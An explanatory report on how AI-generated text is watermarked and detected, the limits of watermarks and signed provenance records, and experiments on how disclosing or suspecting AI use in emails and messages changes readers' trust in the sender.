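Google has used its SynthID watermark in Gemini for longer. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Google already marks most of the text its AI generates. Google has also released the text-watermarking code, according to InfoQ (2026), so other developers can mark the output of their own models. They can't use it to check text for Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

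Outside Europe, most of this marking is voluntary. The United States has no federal requirement, and CEPA, a think tank, notes that California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to mark images, video and audio but not text. If an American asks ChatGPT to write an apology, the text will therefore probably have no watermark, while a current Claude model would mark it.

### Proofread and translated messages

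A watermark is evidence only about who chose the words, so it is hardest to interpret when a model works on text a person has already written.

Anthropic's help page is more cautionary about proofreading than the article it published in mid-August. The help page warns that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, and that the result "can carry a Claude mark" even if the ideas and text came from somewhere else. Axios suggested that press officers who only had Claude clean up a release could give it an AI signature. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the law exempts this kind of help. The mid-August article says that if someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in the corrections, "which might be too few to register".

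The pages don't strictly contradict each other, because the strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude chooses freely. When Claude proofreads a text, it produces every word again, but it is nearly certain to repeat most of them. For those words, the two candidates are the same and the score carries no information. Suppose Claude freely chooses one word in ten in a 1,000-word report and copies the rest. With the one-round figures above, the average rises only to 0.505, about 0.3 standard errors above unmarked text. If the writer says "make this read better" and Claude rewrites half of the report, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and a detector that uses all the rounds may well find the mark.

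So a light proofread should usually go undetected, but "proofread" is a vague term, and people don't always notice how much a model has changed. Anthropic has published no error rates for edited text that would show how much editing can go undetected. The law is also unclear, because Article 50(2) makes an exception for "assistive" uses without defining them, according to Puccetti's study for the European Commission.

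Translation is simpler, because Claude chooses every word of a translation and marks all of it. If a programmer spends an hour writing a careful message in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the message carries a full watermark. If a colleague asks Claude what to say and then rewrites the answer in his own words, his message has no watermark, even though he did less of the thinking. A reader who treated the watermark as a measure of effort would misjudge both of them.

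Anthropic says a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." Similarly, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that a positive result for OpenAI's watermark would not establish who wrote the text or how much a person had edited it. A note at the end of that article discloses that an AI drafted it and human editors revised it, but a watermark check could not show how much they changed.

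### When a detector finds nothing

Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one. The sender may have written every word, but she may also have used a model from a provider that doesn't mark text, or ChatGPT in a country where marking is off by default. The message may also be too short to test. Finding no mark would suggest that she wrote the text herself only if every model she might have used marked its output and the text was long enough.

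New rules are unlikely to close the gap left by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SynthID-Text adds its mark through the software that picks each word, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave that step out. Puccetti suggests "structural marking" for these models, which builds the mark into the model itself.

Rewriting also weakens a mark. Anthropic expects a mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, though it says it is arguable whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. In OpenAI's tests, the detector found the mark in only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words were changed.

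That drop is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, even though the text still has three-quarters of its original words. In SynthID-Text, each word's score depends on the words just before it, so changing one word also scrambles the scores of the next few. If the seed uses four preceding words and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, a word keeps its original score only if it and the four before it are all unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. In the one-round example, the gap for a 1,000-word text would shrink from 3.2 standard errors to about 0.75, making the text about as hard to judge as an unedited 50-word message. OpenAI's method may work differently, and clustered edits do less damage.

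A conscientious sender who reworks a chatbot's draft sentence by sentence removes much of the watermark, even without trying to hide anything. The watermark survives best in messages sent exactly as generated, which are also the kind readers have most reason to mind. For long messages at least, a watermark is therefore slightly better evidence of carelessness than its definition suggests.

### Surviving edits or resisting forgery

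Puccetti finds that marking methods come close to meeting each of the law's requirements separately, but none meets all of them at once. The main conflict is between robustness and reliability, which in this study includes resistance to forgery.

A mark that survives editing can be misused. Suppose Claude drafts a reference that says "I recommend her without hesitation", and someone changes this to "I can't recommend her". Nearly all the words are still Claude's, so the mark remains, and a checker would attribute the altered letter to Claude. Researchers at ETH Zurich have also shown that an outsider could put some earlier watermarks onto human writing, as United Nations University reports. A mark that breaks whenever anyone alters the text prevents this sort of forgery, but a sender can remove it by changing a comma.

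Using both kinds together helps somewhat. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* pairs one watermark that shows where a text came from with another that reveals tampering. Puccetti recommends a similar combination of watermarks and signed records but notes that somebody could remove the signed record, edit the text and leave the watermark in place. Such forgery is probably rare in office disputes, since few people would go to that trouble over a project update, but it might matter a great deal in court.

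Each key finds only its own provider's text, so Anthropic's detector can't identify a message that ChatGPT wrote. The industry has made some progress on a common standard for other media. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading interoperable watermarks based on SynthID. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but built its own system for text.

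Puccetti proposes a central verifier, a public website run by a trusted authority where anyone could submit a text. The site would first check for an authentic signed record and, if there was none, pass the text to the detection system of every participating provider. Alternatively, several trusted third parties could offer the same service, which would require less standardisation.

A central verifier would help someone in Carmen's position more than any better watermark would, because she currently can't run a check at all. But it would cover only participating providers, and the false positives would add up, as they did when Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 style detectors. To limit them, the verifier would need a stricter threshold for each detector, which would raise the minimum length of text it could judge. Checking a colleague's private email would also mean sending it to several AI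 companies. The Code's signatories were due to start work in two task forces in September 2026, partly to share practices and advance the technology, but the Commission has not announced a central verifier.

### Signed records stay with the file

Providers can also attach a record of a file's origin, signed with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the file since it was signed. The common standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the records are called Content Credentials.

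A signed record can carry more detail than a watermark and is very hard to forge. Its weakness is that it is stored in the file's metadata rather than in the content itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes and screenshots among the things that can strip or break it.

Most correspondence never has a signed record. Claude attaches Content Credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images, but a reply in a chat window is just a string of characters, with no place to store a signature. Somebody who copies that reply into an email copies only the characters. Even if the text began in a document with a signed record, the record stays with the document. A watermark is copied with the text because it consists of the words themselves.

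The public can therefore check pictures much more easily than prose. Anthropic offers a free tool that reads its Content Credentials, and OpenAI has a public page for verifying images and audio. Providers can safely let anyone check a signature because the public key can't be used to sign anything. SynthID-Text uses the same key to create and detect a watermark, so a provider that published the key would let others forge the watermark. A company could keep the key private and still run a public checking page, as OpenAI does for its image watermarks, but OpenAI has decided that errors are too frequent to do this for text.

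None of these marks records how the sender used the model. Puccetti discusses a record that could, the provider's own log of what its system produced. He imagines schools using self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can open to see whether a student asked for an explanation or for the finished essay. Such logs would show far more about effort than a watermark does, but the student would have to agree to work inside a monitored system, which few adults would accept for their email.

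## Experiments on what disclosure does to trust in the sender

Few recipients can check an email for a watermark, so they depend mostly on what senders choose to tell them. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how readers react to learning that a sender used AI, usually by showing people the same message with and without a disclosure. The disclosure penalty is how much lower readers rate the sender or the text when the disclosure is included.

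### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona describe 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, participants put less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't. Participants variously judged a supervisor, a subordinate, a professor, an analyst, an artist or an investment fund, and the tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data and making art. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers say they had more than 5,000 participants. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* gives more than 3,000, but the researchers' own figure is probably more reliable.

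Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These figures are presumably falls in average trust ratings, not the percentages of people who stopped trusting the sender.

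In the grading experiment, students trusted a professor who used AI less than one who gave the grading to a teaching assistant, according to Glessmer's (2025) commentary on the article. Both professors had delegated the grading, so delegation alone can't explain the difference in trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that people trust a person who uses AI less than they trust an AI working alone. Algorithm aversion, the distrust of algorithms because they make mistakes, doesn't explain this, since a person can catch some of the AI's mistakes. The researchers think people trust her less because nobody can tell which parts of the job she did herself.

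They attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and a sender who discloses AI use draws attention to having departed from that expectation. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation and supported it. Glessmer adds that breaking the rules loses much more trust than following them earns. The sender presumably gets some credit for honesty, but not enough to make up for the trust she loses by revealing that she used AI.

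### Softer wording and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann tested several wordings meant to make the disclosure sound better. In some, the sender said that AI had only proofread the work, and in others that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Ober reports that trust fell with all of them. More detail may not help either. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures did not.

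Disclosure also reduced trust in the sender whether it was voluntary or required. This is a little surprising, because a voluntary admission is better evidence of honesty than a compulsory one. If readers rewarded honesty much, the loss of trust should have disappeared when disclosure was voluntary.

Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Schilke told Ober that this is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." Readers judge an exposed sender for using AI, as they would one who admits it, and may also suspect her of hiding it.

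The two researchers conclude that disclosing AI use may be the better policy. Whether it better protects a sender's reputation depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose admitting AI use lowers trust in a sender by 2 points and being exposed lowers it by 3. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. For a short email the chance is usually much lower, because neither readers nor detectors are good at identifying AI writing in short texts. A sender who cares only about her reputation will therefore often do better by saying nothing.

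Schilke and Reimann warn in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, that if an institution requires disclosure but doesn't enforce it, people who comply will bear the trust penalty while the others avoid it. They have suggested using AI detectors for enforcement, but Glessmer calls detectors questionable, and she is right about their use on ordinary correspondence.

### What readers think the sender failed to do

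The follow-up tries to say more exactly what readers hold against a sender. Schilke and Reimann first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who tells them that she now uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Fifty-four of them had no concerns about this. The other 76 explained what bothered them, and their complaints were mostly that the practice was unusual, that the manager was "taking the easy route", and that it was insincere in a process that ought to be personal. The sample says little about how common each complaint is, because the researchers asked about these themes one by one. (ChatGPT also did most of the scoring of the answers, which the researchers then checked.)

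They then asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Half the participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen reader who saw no disclosure would report more trust than one who did about 63% of the time, so the two groups' ratings overlapped a good deal.

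Readers who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that a reader first notices something unusual, which makes her ask whether the sender cares about the work and means what he says. Because readers were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the disclosure lowered each rating, but it provides weaker evidence that one judgment leads to the next. The researchers acknowledge that they did not change one judgment separately to see whether it altered the next.

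Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which people imagined a conflict with a colleague who then apologised. Participants found the apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive when the colleague had chosen to use AI tools for it.

Admitting to using the tools didn't help the colleague. This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that admitting AI use reduces trust less than being exposed, but the two teams measured different things. Someone who admits it may seem more trustworthy than someone who gets caught, and their apology can still seem hollow because a machine wrote it. The studies appeared in March 2023, so most participants had probably never used a chatbot to write anything, and people's views of what is an odd way to apologise may have changed since.

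### A kind message that reveals less about the sender

A reader who learns that AI helped with an apology might decide that the sender is cold, since a warm person would have written it himself, or that the apology no longer tells her much about him. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, included unpleasant messages to distinguish these explanations. If AI use makes people look cold, it should make someone who sends an unpleasant message look even colder, but if it only weakens the message as evidence about the sender, it should not make him look any worse and might even make him look better.

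In their first study, 119 people imagined organising neighbourhood events with a friend called John. After one event went badly, John sent a message that either apologised or blamed the participant. Half of each group saw a label stating that "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Each participant saw only one of the four combinations of message and labelling condition (a 2 by 2 design).

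Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like that. The researchers divided the warm-person rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 6/8, or 0.75, which means the message is fairly good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message isn't evidence of either warmth or coldness.

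John's apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the labelled apology gave these readers no evidence of warmth. With the label, the average for the message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50, in the direction the researchers predicted, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

A second study of 280 people added thank-you messages and boasts, and asked directly how warm John seemed. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

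| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he was being nice. The small increases in warmth for the boasting and blaming messages could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues describe AI as a buffer that makes the sender of an unkind message seem less cold, but this goes further than their data. They have shown that the penalty to warmth varies by message and falls on the messages people most want credit for.

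The label lowered John's competence rating in every case, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average, and the size of the drop did not clearly depend on the message. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, about half the reasons readers gave were that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons concerned a lack of regard for the other person, and 11 concerned laziness. Most readers seem to have thought that John meant well but had trouble expressing it.

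This helps reconcile the study with the dismissal letter, an unpleasant message for which disclosure did lower trust. Schilke and Reimann asked whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a task that was critical to them, a question more about relying on him than liking him. John also seemed less competent whatever message he sent. People may also expect a manager to put more personal effort into dismissing someone than a friend puts into a boast.

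GPT-4 wrote all of John's messages, including the unlabelled ones, so readers who rated his unlabelled apology at 5.83 were attributing feelings to him based on a machine's wording. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory, an apology works as proof only while the reader believes it took some thought. The 0.75 and 0.50 scores come close to measuring that belief directly.

### Letters to friends and encyclopedia entries

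If readers object to losing evidence about the sender, the penalty should be smaller for texts that they don't use to judge anyone. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 261 people in Japan. Each participant read a text and rated its author. They then learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The 18 texts included a thank-you letter, a diary entry, a news report and instructions for operating equipment.

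The penalty was larger for letters to friends than for descriptive texts such as the instructions. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how caring the author was fell by roughly half a point more per question for letters, and ratings of trustworthiness fell by about a third of a point more. Competence ratings fell for both, but less for letters than for descriptive texts, where they dropped a good deal. Nakano and colleagues describe this smaller fall as a boost to perceived competence.

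The researchers classed an apology letter as persuasion, so the result for letters to friends doesn't include it. Readers also objected to AI in the apology. One reader lowered the author's rating after learning that AI had contributed 10% of the letter, because using AI "even just a little" made its sincerity doubtful.

GPT-4o had written all 18 texts in full, and the percentages were invented. In 132 of 929 comments, readers cited a mechanical or unnatural style as a reason for their ratings. They may have been right about the style, but the highlighted sentences were no more machine-written than the others. Readers who saw the 0% version, and so believed a person had written everything, often thought better of the author. The researchers compare this to the premium people pay for handmade goods.

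The design resembles discovery more than disclosure, since participants formed an impression of the author and then heard from someone else that AI was involved. They could also easily guess that the researchers expected a change, because they answered the same questions again right after learning about the AI. The differences between kinds of text are more trustworthy than the overall size of the fall, because any pressure to change answers should have applied to every kind.

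### An email that lost almost nothing

The clearest exception to the penalty comes from an experiment on workplace email. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as an email to colleagues or as a social media post. They then told participants that JT had written it alone, that he had used an AI tool to help refine and present his thoughts, or that AI had written it without his help or oversight. The table shows how trustworthy participants found JT, on a scale from 1 to 7.

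| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI assistance | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI assistance lowered JT's rating by about 0.8 points in the post. The drop for the email was 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. People were also about as willing to rely on the AI-assisted messages as on the human-written ones when forming their own opinions. With 87 to 100 people in each group, the true penalty for the email could still be as large as about 0.4 points, but not as large as the penalty for the post.

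One possible reason is that colleagues read an email about remote work mainly for its content, whereas a post is partly meant to present the person who wrote it. The wording may also have mattered. The researchers made the email formal and the post informal to suit each medium, and readers may find AI polish more fitting in formal prose.

JT lost far more, about 1.4 points, when AI wrote the email alone. In that condition, JT neither wrote nor checked the message, so the result doesn't show what readers would think of someone who carefully checked an AI-written email, as many people probably do.

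Sahebi and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't correctly say who had written the text, which removed about a fifth of those in the two AI conditions and 4% of those in the human condition. Uneven exclusions can bias an experiment, but the findings were the same when the researchers included everyone.

### Light and heavy assistance

These experiments all suggest that readers mind heavy use of AI more than light use. Nakano and colleagues' readers rated the author lower on every measure as the stated share of AI text rose. Complaints about laziness or lack of effort came mostly from people who believed that AI had produced at least half the text. Glikson and Asscher found no loss of authenticity when the person apologising used only one of the three AI tools available.

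Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about a manager's congratulatory message written with low, medium or high AI assistance. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% considered the supervisor sincere when the assistance was low, but only 40% to 52% did when it was high. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Participants judged different versions of the message, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than from what they knew about the AI. Congratulations are also close to the worst case for AI assistance, since they convey little except that the manager noticed and was pleased.

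An earlier study by the same two researchers found a less uniform effect. They used ChatGPT and Google's Help Me Write to produce a correction, a congratulation and an apology. According to the University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails*, disclosure made all the ChatGPT messages seem less sincere and caring, but it had this effect on only one of the Google messages. Perhaps people associated the name ChatGPT with having the whole message written for them.

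Schilke and Reimann's result for proofreading is the main evidence that even light AI help reduces trust in the sender. It is hard to reconcile with the email experiment, in which a sender who used AI to refine his thoughts lost almost no trust. The two studies used different tasks. Readers may also doubt a sender who volunteers that AI "only" proofread something, whereas the researchers told participants in the email experiment how the sender had used AI. Light assistance probably reduces trust only slightly in routine work messages. For an apology, the effect seems to depend on the reader.

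The disclosure penalty also leaves out any benefit from using AI, because the experiments compare identical texts. A real sender chooses between her own unlabeled draft and an improved draft with a label. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to judge research abstracts, some of which a model had written or edited. The participants rated the edited abstracts above both the purely human and the purely machine-written ones, including for trustworthiness. A sender who writes badly in her second language might therefore gain more trust from the editing than she loses by disclosing it. That would depend on how much her English was reducing readers' trust, which an experiment with fixed texts can't measure.

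### Readers who use AI themselves

Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller, though still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Using AI often and knowing it well did not remove the penalty. In the Japanese study, people who rated their own AI skills highly were more tolerant, and a few thought better of an author for using AI well. Coman and Cardon's earlier survey also found frequent users more positive. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because people who are confident in their AI skills tend to like AI too. The studies did not assign anyone to become skilled, so they cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of liking AI.

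People judge their own use of AI more leniently than other people's. Cardon and Coman's participants rated their own use about the same whether it was light or heavy, but judged heavy use more strictly when it was a supervisor's. Glessmer quotes Schilke and Reimann's conclusion that "individuals condemn others for using AI—even when doing so themselves".

People also seem to misjudge how they will react as readers. Participants in the email experiment rated the importance of disclosure at 5.4 out of 7 on average. When asked how a disclosure would affect their opinion of a text, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 meant no effect and higher numbers meant a better opinion. Yet those who learned of AI use in JT's post trusted him less. If a sender asks colleagues whether they would mind AI use, their sincere answers may therefore be wrong.

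In 16 experiments on creative writing, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), readers also rated the writing itself lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped with it. The experiments had 27,491 participants, many more than any of the studies of messages. Perceived authenticity accounted for the effect. The penalty persisted when the researchers tried several ways of reducing it that earlier work had suggested. These results make it less likely that the findings for emails come from a few badly chosen scenarios, although people may want authenticity from a poem for reasons that don't apply to a project update.

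### From invented senders to real colleagues

Nearly all of these studies use vignettes, short invented scenarios that participants imagine themselves in. Vignettes are good at showing cause because researchers assign participants at random and change only the disclosure, so any difference between the groups must come from the disclosure or from chance. Comparing real emails couldn't isolate the effect of disclosure in this way, since people who disclose AI use differ in many ways from people who don't.

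The percentages from these experiments are poor guides to how much trust a particular sender would lose in an office. A participant reads one message from a stranger, sees a prominent statement about AI and immediately rates the sender, with hardly anything else to go on. A real recipient may skim past the same statement while looking for the delivery date. But a real apology concerns a real injury, and the recipient may mind the use of AI much more than someone imagining the injury for a small payment. The experiments can therefore overstate or understate the loss of trust.

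The most obvious omission from a vignette is any history between sender and reader. Schilke and Reimann describe their subject as "swift trust", the kind people form in first encounters, and say that established relationships remain an open question. Readers learn more about a sender's skill than about her intentions from a shared history, so it should protect her reputation for competence better than her reputation for sincerity.

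There is a little evidence on longer exchanges. Sahebi and colleagues cite work by Nkembuh (2025) on professionals collaborating remotely, in which AI-mediated communication lowered trust at first. With suitable openness about the AI, satisfaction with negotiations later rose and professional relationships became stronger. If that holds up elsewhere, the vignettes measure only the first reaction, before any recovery.

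Culture may also matter. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British participants. The Japanese study also found a penalty, but it is only one study and used a different method.

Schilke and Reimann's theory implies that disclosure should reduce trust less as AI use becomes ordinary, because readers are troubled first by how unusual it is. The small loss of trust for AI-assisted work email could be an early sign of this, but it could equally reflect the kind of message. The studies differ too much in their texts and questions to compare one year with another, so testing the prediction would require repeating the same experiment at intervals.

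The penalty for disclosure could shrink without readers becoming more accepting of senders who disclose AI use. The penalty is the difference in trust between readers who see a disclosure and readers who don't, and in most of these experiments the second group probably assumed that a person had written the message. If people come to suspect AI in everything they read, their trust in unlabelled messages will fall towards their trust in labelled ones, and the measured penalty will shrink.

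## Experiments on undisclosed and suspected AI use

Most disclosure experiments don't measure what readers assume about a message with no disclosure. Zhu and Molnar did so by telling one group of readers nothing about how the sender had written the message.

### Four groups, one email

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. Alex was a friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be a nanny, an applicant for a data analyst job, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but the recruitment notice and the instructions didn't mention AI.

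After reading the email, one group learned that Alex had written it "word by word". Another learned that a chatbot had generated all of it and that Alex had changed nothing. A third learned that either could be true, and the fourth received no information about who wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into a score, with 0 as the average for that scenario.

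| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who knew nothing about how the text was written thought as highly of Alex as readers who believed Alex had written all of it. The penalty for known AI use was very large, at 1.69 standard deviations, probably in part because Alex hadn't written or edited any of the text in that case.

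These readers had good reason to think of AI, because 46% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Yet on average they guessed that only 42% of Americans and 34% of the people close to them had ever done so.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 other adults. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the new scenarios included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, a dating profile and a social media post about an internship. Readers who weren't told how the text was written again rated the sender as if a person had written it, and assumed just as much mental effort had gone into it. The researchers were surprised that heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else, even though these users knew from experience how easily a chatbot can write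 a warm message.

### The impression as a weighted average

Zhu and Molnar compare their readers with a simple model of how someone should judge a sender when the author is uncertain:

impression = (chance of a human × impression if human) + (chance of AI × impression if AI)

Suppose a reader would rate a sender at 6 for writing a message herself and 3 for having AI write it. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI wrote it, the rating should be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.8. A reader who never considers that AI might have written it would give a 6.

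The same equation can be used to estimate from the ratings how likely readers seem to have thought it was that AI wrote the email. Among readers who learned that the writer could be either a human or AI, the average impression was 0.26 below the score for a human writer. The gap between the human and AI scores was 1.33. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an implied chance of AI of about 19%. For readers who knew nothing about who wrote the email, the same calculation gives zero, or about 6% at most allowing for the margin of error.

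Zhu and Molnar call even the 19% group's impressions overly positive, but this is debatable. The 46% figure counts everyone who used AI for at least one message in two weeks, even if only for editing. On average, participants had done this on about two of the fourteen days. The share of emails that a chatbot wrote from start to finish must have been much lower than 46%, so 19% may have been a sensible guess.

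The result for readers who knew nothing is harder to dismiss. A reminder that AI use was possible lowered the impression of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13, although it contained no information about Alex. People evidently had some belief about how common AI writing was but didn't apply it until someone mentioned AI.

Zoe Purcell and colleagues found something similar in a survey experiment. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that American participants put the likelihood that other people would use AI communication tools at 71 out of 100, and their own at 40. The data are from 2021 and 2022 and cover voice and video tools as well as text. But people can expect others in general to use AI and still not think of it when a particular friend writes to them.

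The backwards calculation assumes that readers average the two impressions. Zhu and Molnar point out that some may instead give the sender the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled. Such readers might think AI use quite likely and still rate Alex highly, in which case 19% understates their suspicion.

### Why silence pays

In the illustrative ratings, a sender who used AI gets a 3 if she discloses it. If she says nothing, she gets the same rating as everyone else who says nothing, so what she gains by not disclosing depends on how suspicious readers are.

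| Chance of AI that readers assume | Rating of anyone who says nothing | AI user's gain from silence | Human writer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers were in the top row, where readers penalize only people who admit using AI. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate and polished unless they admit using it, and questioned why they would.

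Growing suspicion alone doesn't remove the advantage of silence over disclosure, which shrinks but remains in every row. The suspicion hurts people who write their own messages. They can't set themselves apart by typing "I wrote this myself", because people who didn't can type it just as easily. If they could prove it, they would all have reason to do so, and readers could then treat silence as a sign of AI.

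When some senders disclose AI use, the ratings of those who stay silent rise, provided readers know how common AI use is. Suppose 40 of 100 senders used AI and none of them admits it, so everyone is rated 4.8. If ten of the 40 then disclose it, those ten are rated 3. AI users now make up only 30 of the 90 silent senders, so the rating for all 90 rises to 5, including the 30 who are still hiding their AI use.

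Suspicion also makes the risk of exposure matter more. If an exposed sender is rated 2, staying silent is the better choice at 0% suspicion unless the chance of exposure is above 75%. At 80% suspicion, that threshold drops to about 38%. Disapproval of secrecy itself may not add much. Setionago reports that people in Purcell's first study, who saw both disclosed and secret AI use, rated disclosed use as clearly more acceptable (3.41 against 2.72 out of 5). In the second study, where each person saw only one kind, as an email recipient normally does, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

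Disclosure can also help a sender who used AI only lightly when readers suspect heavier use. A sender who says she had a model tidy her English might score 5. If she said nothing, she would score 3.6 among readers in the bottom row, who assume that a machine probably wrote everything.

The machine-learning experts who judged research abstracts for Akpinar and colleagues may have been readers of this kind. They trusted an abstract more when they learned that a model had assisted with it, and they were often suspicious of abstracts with no disclosure, even those written entirely by people. AI help is routine in their field, so they had good reason to wonder whether it had been used. Someone reading a thank-you note from a friend probably wouldn't scrutinize it as closely.

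### Readers who expect a mixture

In 2019, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues reported three experiments on how the possibility of AI authorship affects readers' trust. Participants read short Airbnb host profiles, all written by the hosts themselves, and rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted each host to keep a clean home, care about guests' needs and not cheat them.

In the first experiment, half of the 389 participants included in the analysis believed that an AI system had generated all the profiles from information the hosts supplied, after watching a short video of this imaginary system at work. Average trust was 66.6 in both groups.

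In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, without saying which. This time, the more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner* who pass for human.

Suspicion and distrust can occur together without one causing the other, since a reader who dislikes a host for some other reason may be quicker to call his profile machine-written. To address this in the third experiment, the researchers chose 15 profiles that earlier readers had found AI-like and 15 they had found human-like, then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' reported regression.

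| What participants believed or did | Trust, human-like profiles | Trust, AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Believed hosts wrote everything | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Believed in a mixture, saw no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Believed in a mixture, saw labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Believed in a mixture, first judged who wrote each profile | 69.4 | 66.2 |

The effect is real but small, and it was weakest in the condition where it would matter most, when participants expected a mixture and saw no labels. There, AI-like profiles lost less than a point, and most of the change came from human-like profiles gaining two. That result was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for some people being more trusting than others. When participants had to judge who wrote each profile, the AI-like ones lost about five points. In this group, profiles that participants called "definitely human-written"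 averaged 78.3 and those they called "definitely AI-generated" averaged 61.7, but, as before, participants may have judged a profile to be AI-generated because they disliked the host.

Readers in the first experiment didn't mind AI at all, even though many later experiments found a disclosure penalty. One likely reason is that every host used the same system, so readers couldn't learn anything about a particular host from its use. When only some hosts use AI, readers can hold the choice against them, and one participant wondered "what else they'll be lazy about." If this explanation is right, the penalty might largely disappear in an office where everyone openly drafts with AI, though in most offices presumably only some people do so. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and a host's profile is less personal than an apology.

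### Suspecting the person you are talking to

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied suspicion of AI use in live conversation. They paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The software randomly gave some of them "smart replies", short suggested responses that a person can send with one tap. Participants could not see whether a partner's message was a smart reply, and afterwards they rated how often they thought their partner had used them.

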